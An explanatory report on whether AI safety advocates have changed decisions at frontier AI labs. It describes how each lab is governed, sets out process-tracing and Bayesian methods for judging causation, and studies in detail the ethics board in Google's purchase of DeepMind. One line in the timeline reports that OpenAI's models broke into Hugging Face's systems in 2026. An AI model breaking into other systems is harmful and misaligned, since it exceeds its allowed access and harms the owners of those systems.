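# Documented cases of AI safety advocates changing decisions by frontier AI lab leaders

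## Who the advocates are, who decides at the labs, and what counts as a case

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the risk that their systems cause a catastrophe. Much of their work is public, such as writing books and papers, signing open letters and testifying to legislatures. A few have also dealt privately with leaders of the top AI companies, through talks, emails, negotiations over money and drafts of company policy. On several occasions since 2014, a company then made a decision close to what an advocate had asked for. These cases are few and unevenly documented, but they are the starting point for judging whether private engagement works.

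Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

### The worry

The advocates' first fear is loss of control. Developers train their models on large amounts of data instead of writing out the behaviour line by line, and nobody has a method that guarantees a trained system has the aims its makers intended. A system far more capable than people, with aims slightly different from theirs, might act against their wishes and keep them from correcting it. The second fear is catastrophic misuse. A model with enough biological knowledge to help a researcher might also help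 a novice make a weapon.

The advocates themselves disagree about how close either danger is. The researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a real risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that he did not think catastrophic risk from the systems of that time was high. He also described a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial among other efforts, it still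 had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In that zone the evidence does not settle what a lab should do, so a good deal depends on its leaders' judgement, which advocates can try to influence.

The usual argument against trusting the labs to be careful on their own is economic. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that the rewards for more capable AI come quickly and go to the company that builds it, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people, so competing firms spend too little on safety. Anthropic accepts that much of this applies to itself. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains its unusual governance structure, Anthropic argues that the more harm a company can do to outsiders, the less ordinary corporate governance can be expected to protect them.

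### Who holds the power to decide

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Each frontier lab departs from this pattern in some way, and that determines whom an advocate has to persuade.

Control by a founder is the simplest arrangement. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in a share swap that valued the lab at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. Musk holds 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*, so an advocate who wants xAI to change course needs his agreement. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta through shares that carry extra votes.

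Google DeepMind began as an independent start-up in London. Its founders sold it to Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, now has final authority over it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together still hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes. After a sale, founders keep only as much independence as the contract or the buyer's goodwill allows, so their bargaining power is greatest when they sell.

A non-profit oversees OpenAI's business. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, but its power comes from special rights that, according to OpenAI, let it appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time.

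It is unclear how much this restrains the chief executive, Sam Altman, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who are not also on the company's board, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), before a new model is released, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, Altman or someone he designates decides, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. Jordan News credits the committee with "final authority" over releases, which is a fair description of its veto, but Altman or his designee decides first.

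Formal power can also fail in practice. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted him out left. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's staff and investors hold power that is not written in any charter. It is weak evidence about safety arguments because, as Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

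A trust and the founders share control of Anthropic's board. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trust has five trustees at full strength, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The founders control the election of the other three directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the founders decide by majority, one vote each, how to cast it. This arrangement stayed in place after Anthropic listed on the stock exchange in November 2026.

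Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and the original design let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board has a safety and risk committee, which at the time of the filing consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It is unclear who would decide whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on that decision.

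Although the labs are structured differently, an advocate needs to change the minds of only a small group of people at any one of them. This makes private engagement worth trying, but it also means that few people witnessed what was said, and most of them have a stake in how the events are described.

### The people and organisations that recur

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that AI far more capable than people could end human life.
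- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the same concern to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, put money into both DeepMind and Anthropic in their early years.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy; the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* lists a later post at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, and his present one at Anthropic.
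- Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).
- METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It began inside ARC as ARC Evals, and METR announced the new name on 4 December 2023.
- Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI safety since 2015, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, by GiveWell's account (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

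These advocates disagree about what to ask of a lab. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction per unit of what he calls "business pain", and fears that demands that hurt a company a lot but add little safety will produce a backlash. Yudkowsky puts little faith in voluntary promises. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, he wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in it (quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The two would also judge success differently, since a company that adopts a flexible policy has done roughly what Karnofsky hoped for, while Yudkowsky may see no change at all.

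### What counts as a case

A case of possible influence requires a safety-related decision with a known date, an identifiable advocate, and contact between the advocate and the people who made the decision. Safety-related decisions include whether and in what form to release a model, how much research to publish, which outsiders may test a system, and what rules the company sets for itself. These criteria establish only that influence was possible, and it is harder to establish whether the advocate changed the decision.

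Each case needs a date because an argument cannot cause a decision that came before it. Each case also needs a named advocate, which excludes the influence of general opinion. This is a real loss, since a book that half an industry has read may have had more influence than any email, but nobody is likely to find a document that ties it to one decision.

Contact matters because publication dates can mislead about who influenced whom. Karnofsky recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies, which are rules linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic announced its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, the date on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2023), and METR published its own description of such policies a week later. Those dates alone would suggest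 that METR followed Anthropic. Evidence of a pitch is more likely to be found in private correspondence and memory than in blog posts.

Public officials and campaigners also press labs. In 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its non-profit's control of the business. OpenAI said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Unlike an advocate who has only an argument, an attorney general can take a charity to court. Such episodes are most useful as a comparison, since they show what labs do when someone can compel them.

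"Advocate" is the hardest of these terms to apply, because the same people often appear as both advocates and decision-makers. Mustafa Suleyman, who pressed Google for safety conditions when it bought DeepMind, was one of DeepMind's founders. Karnofsky pitched scaling policies from outside in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined the staff full-time in January 2025. He then led the 2026 rewrite that moved the policy away from hard commitments, and he takes "significant responsibility" for the change. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees with their own ideas about safety before they left to start the company.

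Christiano has changed roles more than anyone else. After working at OpenAI and ARC, he became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust in 2023. He later worked on testing frontier models for the United States government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, promising to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role. *OpenAI Report Card* attributes the appointment to the pressure OpenAI was under. Its agreement with California required it to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, the deadline was about six weeks away, and the company was facing an uproar over its safety practices. The deadline explains why OpenAI appointed someone, but not why it chose Christiano, a known critic of the industry's safeguards. The advocates' long work on the subject may have influenced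 that choice.

A workable rule is to classify people by the post they held on the day of the decision. Someone with no authority inside the deciding company is an advocate. Suleyman therefore counts as an advocate in relation to Google, though he was a decision-maker at DeepMind. Karnofsky counts as an advocate in 2023 and an insider in 2026. Testimony may still be biased, because someone who has since joined the company has reasons to remember its decisions favorably, and someone who helped design a policy has reasons to think it mattered.

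### The episodes by date

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind and accepts conditions about safety.
- January 2016: OpenAI's founders discuss by email an essay that questions open publication of AI research, and agree that they should share less as their work advances.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy makes a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky takes a seat on its board.
- February 2019: OpenAI holds back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and begins to release it in steps.
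- May 2021: Tallinn leads the first large investment in Anthropic.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, which ARC Evals had tested beforehand.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and he returns within days.
- May 2025: OpenAI announces that its non-profit will keep control of the business.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy and drops the commitment to pause.
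- July to September 2026: OpenAI's models break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face; labs pause some of their work and promise to admit outside inspectors.

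## How to tell whether an advocate caused a decision

A company that adopts a safety rule after an advocate asked for one may have acted on the request, or it may have been about to adopt the rule anyway. Saying that the advocate caused the decision is a claim about the counterfactual, which is what the company would have decided if the advocate had done nothing. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and statistics are little help because there are only about a dozen episodes and no two are alike.

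Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars and treaties, and many of them use a method called process tracing. The investigator lists the possible explanations of a single event, works out what evidence each would lead us to expect in the documents, and checks whether it is there. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes the method as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps distinguish one explanation from another. Much of the work is description. An investigator needs to know what a company decided, when, and in what words before asking why, so Collier suggests starting with a narrative or a timeline.

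### The four tests

Collier sets out four tests, adapting categories from the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether failing one rules out an explanation and whether passing one is enough to confirm it. In an imaginary case, a lab postpones a model's release by three months after an advocate wrote to the chief executive to urge a delay. The rival explanations are that the product was unfinished, that a regulator had begun asking questions, and that the chief executive had wanted more time all along.

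Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible but neither confirms it nor rules it out. Suppose the company's announcement thanks the advocate and eleven other experts for their input. The advocate may have influenced the decision, but companies also thank people whose advice they ignored. Several pieces of such evidence can still give an explanation more support together than any one of them does alone.

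A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. If the letter caused the delay, it must have reached the company before the company decided. The explanation passes if a company email forwarded the letter a week before the decision, and fails if board minutes show that the company decided a week before the letter arrived. Passing proves little, since the regulator may have written in the same week. The relevant date is that of first contact, because publication dates would wrongly rule out METR as an influence on Anthropic's first scaling policy.

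Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. An example here would be a message in which the chief executive admits to the head of product that she had been ready to release the model on Tuesday and that the letter changed her mind. Most decisions leave no such message, because people settle them in conversation.

Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. For the delayed model, it might be minutes showing that the directors had approved the release, that the product was ready and no regulator had been in touch, and that they reversed their vote after reading the letter, for the reasons it gave. Single documents of this kind are rare in social science, as Collier notes, and investigators usually have to combine several weaker pieces of evidence instead.

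His running example of this is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse's trainer. Holmes rules out one suspect because only someone in the trainer's household could have drugged the stable boy, and he rules out the trainer because the man could not have shattered his own skull. That leaves the horse. The clues against it are mostly weak, and Holmes reaches his verdict largely by elimination.

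Elimination is riskier here than in the story with its three suspects, because a decision by a lab's leaders may have a cause that no outsider has thought of. Several causes may also work together. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorses Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. For example, an advocate's letter might persuade a chief executive who was already nervous about regulators, in which case both the letter and the regulators helped cause the decision.

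Which test a clue counts as also depends on what the investigator assumes. The dead trainer's surgical knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if carrying such a knife is extraordinary, but only a straw in the wind if it is merely odd. Wording that appears in both an advocate's draft and a company's policy raises the same problem. A rare phrase or a copied mistake is strong evidence that someone at the company worked from the draft, while a phrase widely used in the field that year is only a straw in the wind.

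### The same reasoning with numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, regard the four named tests as unnecessary, because evidence differs in strength by degree. They would put one question to every document: how much more likely is it under one explanation than under a rival? The answer goes into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

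P(A | E) / P(R | E) = [P(A) / P(R)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | R)]

A is the explanation that the advocate changed the decision. R is the rival explanation, that the company would have made the same decision anyway. E is the document. P(A) is the prior, the probability of A before seeing the document, and P(A | E) is the probability of A after seeing it. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the document if A is true divided by the probability of finding it if R is true.

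Two calculations with invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that A and R are the only possibilities and that A has a prior probability of 0.3. The prior odds of A are then 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the company publicly thanks the advocate, and that such thanks are twice as likely if the advocate mattered. The odds double to about 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.46 (0.86 divided by 1.86). If the evidence is instead a candid private message that is ten times as likely if the advocate mattered, the odds rise to about 4.3 and the probability to about 0.81.

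A company's public thanks to an advocate are weaker evidence of influence than an executive's frank message to a colleague. Public thanks take little effort and make the company look responsible, so it has reason to offer them whether or not it took the advice. The executive gains little by crediting an outsider who did not matter. If the real reason for the decision was an unfinished product, she would probably say so.

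If we give each document its own probabilities, we can also calculate what its absence implies. Suppose the company would thank the advocate in public with probability 0.8 if the advice mattered and 0.4 if it did not, and a candid private message would exist with probability 0.2 if the advice mattered and 0.02 if it did not. The ratios are still two and ten. If no public thanks appear, the probability that the advocate mattered falls from 0.3 to about 0.13. If no private message exists, it falls only to about 0.26. The thanks are therefore a little like a hoop test, and the message is a little like a smoking gun. In practice, the probability should fall even less when no message has been found, because an outsider who has not seen one cannot conclude that nobody wrote it.

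The conclusion also depends on the prior probability. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own prior. The table uses several priors, again with illustrative numbers.

| Prior that the advocate mattered | After evidence twice as likely | After evidence ten times as likely | After evidence a thousand times as likely |
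|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.81 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | Above 0.99 |

The last column is roughly where Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive. They measure the weight of evidence in decibels. A ratio of two is about 3 decibels, close to the smallest change in loudness that people notice, and a ratio of ten is 10 decibels. Decisive evidence needs about 30 decibels, or a ratio of about 1,000. By that standard, even the candid private message leaves considerable doubt, and a sceptic who started at 0.1 would finish close to even odds.

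The strength of the evidence also depends on which rival explanation the investigator considers. Fairfield and Charman warn against testing an explanation against its bare negation, because "something else caused it" covers too many possibilities to have a definite likelihood. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene counts heavily against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. If the rival explanation for our imaginary delay is an unfinished product, the company has an obvious motive to present the delay as prudence, so its thanks to a safety expert carry almost no weight. If the rival is a law that openly required the delay, the company would more naturally have cited the law, so the thanks count for more.

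When causes might have combined, Fairfield and Charman advise treating each mixture as a separate hypothesis: entirely one cause, mostly one, an equal share, and so on. This is sound in principle, but for most decisions at AI labs the evidence will support only a coarser conclusion. It is hard to imagine a document that would distinguish "mostly competition, with some help from the advocate" from "competition and the advocate equally".

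They also concede that numbers assigned to qualitative evidence are partly arbitrary. Critics have asked whether the exercise is worth the effort, and Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more positive view of what it can add. Anyone who draws a causal conclusion from a case study is already making these judgements, and Bayesian analysis makes them explicit. This modest argument, which Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, credits to Macartan Humphreys, is probably the best one for the method. Two people who disagree about a company's thank-you can at least find out whether they disagree about the prior or about how freely companies thank people. Precise probabilities for real episodes at AI labs would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

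### Who supplies the evidence

Almost everything known about these episodes comes from people with a stake in them. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony only as evidence that a particular person said something, then asking what that person would have said under each explanation. They imagine a president's adviser who tells an interviewer that the president's public appeals persuaded congress to pass a pension reform. The adviser might well have said the same thing if bribes had persuaded congress instead.

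Advocates have reasons to claim credit. Donors want results, and people tend to remember their own part in a decision better than other people's. Advocates also have a reason to understate their influence, since one who boasts of having persuaded a chief executive may not get another meeting. Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when an advocate admits that a company ignored the advice, or a company admits that it gave in to an advocate.

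Companies thank advisers partly for the publicity, and they may prefer to credit a friendly adviser over an unfriendly official. When a company lists several influences on a decision, as OpenAI did in 2025 with civic leaders and two attorneys general, readers can't tell from the list how much each one mattered.

Private emails from the time of a decision are usually better evidence, because people wrote them before anyone knew how things would turn out. Many become public only through lawsuits, as with the emails from Musk's case against Altman and OpenAI. Each side in a lawsuit picks the messages that help its case, so the collection may mislead even if every email is genuine. It also leaves out phone calls and conversations in corridors. An email to the advocate calls for more caution than one between colleagues, because the sender may write "you convinced me" just to be polite.

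Biographies and long magazine articles fill some of these gaps, but they rely on participants' memories. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis is an important example. People who give a writer many hours of interviews tend to shape the story more than people who decline. Agreement between participants can also be weaker evidence than it seems if they have been telling each other the same story for ten years.

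Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher a story that a newspaper had printed seven months earlier. The informant may have got it from the newspaper, so the second account adds less evidence than the first. The same applies to accounts of an advocate's influence. Suppose the prior probability that the advocate mattered is 0.3, and each of three statements is twice as likely to be made if the advocate mattered than if not. Three independent statements would raise the probability to about 0.77, but three that repeat one press release would raise it only to about 0.46.

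Confidentiality agreements keep some of the best witnesses from speaking. An outside tester, a departing employee or a party to a sale may know exactly why a company changed course but have signed an agreement not to discuss it. The company can usually release people from these agreements when it likes what they would say, so the testimony that becomes public is probably more favorable to the company than what stays private.

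The last gap in the record is failed attempts. A chief executive who ignores an advocate's email does not announce it, and the advocate may keep quiet in the hope of trying again. The known cases are therefore mostly ones where a company did something an advocate wanted. Nobody has counted the attempts, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often private engagement works.

### A base rate from shareholder engagement

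Investors who press companies to change sometimes keep records of their failed attempts as well as their successful ones. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) used such records from a large asset manager that had spent years lobbying companies in which it held shares. The manager's staff wrote to, telephoned and met executives, either to raise awareness of a problem or to request a specific change. The researchers grouped all the contacts with one company about one issue into a sequence, and counted the sequence as a success if the manager had recorded a "milestone", an improvement in what the company did.

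*Active Ownership*, a summary by Karakaş (2015), reports on 2,152 sequences of investor contacts with 613 American public companies between 1999 and 2009, of which 18% succeeded. Requests about corporate governance succeeded 24% of the time, and environmental and social requests, which are closer to what AI safety advocates ask for, succeeded 13% of the time. A success took two or three contacts and nearly a year and a half on average. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the means to change, if the same manager had succeeded with them before, and if other investors joined in. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) later studied a network of investors who act together and found that having some investors lead while others support them was effective.

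The 18% success rate measures how often companies changed after the manager contacted them, whether or not the contact caused the change. The manager recorded these changes itself, as "milestones". An earlier version of the paper, Dimson, Karakaş and Li's *Active Ownership* (2012), describes a technology company that the manager contacted three times between December 2006 and February 2007 about its environmental record. The company announced new commitments in May 2007, and the manager logged a milestone. But Greenpeace had made its own demand before the manager's first letter, and two environmental proposals from shareholders were on the agenda for the company's coming annual meeting. Across the sample, 46.6% of engagements came shortly after public news about the target company, and some of that news concerned the same issue. The study's design also pushes the rate down, because the data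 stop in mid-2009 and the researchers counted attempts still under way as failures.

The figure applies only loosely to AI labs. The asset manager was a part-owner that could vote and file proposals, although its average stake was 0.1%. Investors with more power succeeded more often. Dimson and colleagues cite two studies of hedge funds that found success rates of 40.6% and 60%. Most AI safety advocates own nothing in the company they are trying to persuade, though a few have been investors or directors. The companies in the sample were mostly large and mature, and some of the requests were as mild as asking for a sustainability report, whereas a frontier lab that delays a model may fall behind its competitors. On the other hand, a handful of people run each lab, and some advocates have known them for years, an advantage that a fund manager writing to hundreds of companies rarely has.

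The 18% also can't be applied directly to the AI labs, because it is the share of requests that were followed by a change, while in the AI cases we start from a change and ask whether the request caused it. To get from one to the other, we would have to know how many of the companies that changed would have done so anyway. If, purely for illustration, 12 or 13 of every 18 would have, then requests caused about 30% of the apparent successes, which is the prior in the calculations above. Nobody knows the true number. We should still expect most requests to fail, even when a professional makes them repeatedly, so there have probably been many more failed attempts to influence AI labs than apparent successes.

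### Four questions for every case

1. Was there contact before the decision? This is the hoop test. The contact has to be between the advocate and someone who took part in the decision, and it has to come before the decision itself, which may be months earlier than the announcement.

2. Did the deciders say or show that it moved them? What they wrote privately at the time counts for more than what they said publicly afterwards. They can also show it through conduct, for example by reversing a plan soon after a meeting or by adopting an advocate's unusual wording.

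3. How well do rival explanations do? The usual rivals are competition, law, publicity and a belief that the leader already held. A good rival has to account for the timing and the form of the decision as well as its general direction. If a company would have become more cautious anyway but took its particular rule from an advocate, the advocate influenced the rule and not the caution.

4. Did the decision last? The answer has little bearing on who caused the decision, since an advocate may truly have caused something that the company abandoned a year later. It matters for how much the influence was worth. A promise that a company drops as soon as it becomes expensive may have been easy to win because the company expected it to cost nothing.

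## The safety conditions in Google's purchase of DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the start-up had no products and was trying to build AGI. DeepMind's founders demanded an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology, and Google agreed to set one up as part of the deal. This is the earliest case in this report and the only one in which a safety demand became a term of a sale.

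### The bargaining

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis, who ran it, had been a chess prodigy and video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, was the first large backer. Musk invested about $8 million in 2013 and has said he did so to keep watch on AI's progress.

Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer, which would have affected how much it could ask for. Hodson wrote in the 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. But according to Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, by late 2012 Thiel no longer wanted to invest more, and Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took.

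In either version, several buyers wanted the company. Musk may have stirred Google's interest by boasting to Google co-founder Larry Page about his investment. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, but the founders turned him down. Facebook offered more money than Google did. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg after talking to him because Zuckerberg did not think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

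Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to make Google accept an independent ethics and safety board. Rival bids gave him and his partners leverage, since Google could lose the company by refusing. Jaan Tallinn, who had a stake in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms and DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He added that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations.

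The lower price the founders accepted is only weak evidence of how much the board's oversight mattered to them, because Google's offer had other attractions. Google could supply enormous computing power, it let DeepMind stay in London as a separate unit, and Page had been interested in AI for most of his career. The founders may have accepted less money for any of these reasons.

### What Google agreed to

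The public learned of the ethics board from a leak. On 26 January 2014, The Information, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Google had agreed to set up the board to ensure that nobody abused DeepMind's technology. It put the price at more than $500 million and wrote that Google had beaten Facebook to the purchase. Other outlets repeated the story but could add little. Popular Science, in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, described the board as a reported condition of the sale and admitted it had no idea what that meant in practice.

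Five years later, a person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, and that senior barristers in London had drafted it. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, and Google could not unilaterally take over the company's intellectual property. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

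The board described in the 2014 report could be a panel of advisers whom Google is free to ignore, whereas Hodson's source described a legal transfer of control. The 2014 report is safer evidence because its sources spoke before anyone knew how the arrangement would turn out. Hodson's source spoke while DeepMind was trying to win more independence from Google, so people on DeepMind's side had a reason to describe the contract as strong. The source may still have been right, but neither company has published the contract.

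According to later accounts, the terms also banned military use. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, treats the ban as an established fact and contrasts it with Google's later work for the American military. The ban fits the founders' and investors' concerns at the time. Tallinn, for example, cited an arms race in autonomous weapons as a reason to have such boards. But without the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the ban covered only systems that DeepMind built or everything at Google that drew on its research. As Google merged the two research programmes, whether the ban had any effect came to depend on that distinction.

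The evidence that Google promised a board as part of the sale is much better. The 2014 leak, Tallinn's statement, DeepMind's later confirmations and the participants' accounts to Mallaby all support this. These sources are not fully independent, since most of them probably trace back to the same few people. But DeepMind spoke on the record while Google owned the company, and Google had no reason to let it confirm a promise that was never made.

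### The meeting at SpaceX

Only one meeting of the board is known. Mallaby places it at SpaceX in August 2015. The guests included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. They heard DeepMind's plans, and the meeting ended without agreement.

Before the end of the year, Musk helped found OpenAI, a competing laboratory, with Hoffman among its early backers. Hassabis was angry. According to Mallaby, he had invited the two men in good faith, and they had used what they learned about his plans against him. He had also hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful project, and a second laboratory with famous backers made that much less likely.

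The meeting probably did not cause OpenAI's founding. Emails from Musk's lawsuit show that Altman was already proposing a new AI laboratory to him in May 2015, three months before the August meeting, so the idea did not come from what Musk heard there. Musk also had older grievances. DeepMind had turned down his bid, and he had fallen out with Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. He still worried about DeepMind after OpenAI was founded, and told OpenAI's leaders in a 2016 email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". What he learned at the SpaceX meeting may have made him more determined or better informed. Even so, the meeting exposed a flaw in the board's design. The outsiders who knew enough about AI to judge DeepMind's plans, and cared enough to attend, were also the people most likely to start a rival.

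DeepMind did not hint at any of this in public. In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would make information about the board public. He replied that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He said its purpose for the time being was to educate its members, and that nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement. "Convened" is accurate if the board had met once, but "progressing very well" is hard to reconcile with a meeting that had ended without agreement five months earlier, after which one of the guests had launched a competitor.

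When the newspaper asked again a year later, DeepMind still would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had ever officially met. A spokesperson stressed the need for independent experts from outside AI with long experience of ethical questions in other sciences, and said that bringing them up to date took a lot of time. This sounds more like a plan for a new board than a description of a working one. In the same article, Nick Bostrom defended the slow pace, arguing that the board was meant for long-term questions, so setting it up well mattered more than setting it up quickly. That was a reasonable view in 2017, when AGI seemed distant to most people, but it depended on someone continuing to build the board, and outsiders could not check whether anyone was.

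### The attempt to leave Google

By then, DeepMind's founders were seeking a more ambitious remedy. Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which could own separate businesses alongside the search engine. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of them, as Google's self-driving car project later did under the name Waymo.

Mallaby writes that the founders wanted to replace the first board with a nine-seat board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. If that board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed the votes of at least two independent members to outvote the other. The independent members would therefore have decided disputes between the laboratory and its owner, rather than only advising on them.

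Alphabet's leaders opposed separating DeepMind. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, was among those who argued that AI was too strategic to let go, and Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google itself. Their objections were reasonable, because Waymo could expect to sell to many customers, while DeepMind's only customer was Google, which had bought the company for its research and was paying for all of it. A board with a duty to shareholders would struggle to justify handing the most valuable part of that research to a body it did not control.

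The founders also planned to leave Google, with $5 billion in pledges from outside backers. Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting and then backed OpenAI, pledged $1 billion of that. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff they intended to break away. The two sides reached a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points that precedes the binding contract, in 2018, but the deal then collapsed.

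In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman had set up in 2016 to build software for British hospitals. He had appointed a panel of outside reviewers who were unpaid and free to speak publicly, and had written that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice of the change. DeepMind replied that no contract had moved yet and none would without the partners' consent.

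One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit the panel in December 2017. Several people familiar with the event said that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak made the panel more radical than Bracken thought. If the story is true, Suleyman, the founder who had pressed Google hardest to accept outside oversight, was unwilling to give outsiders much power over his own division.

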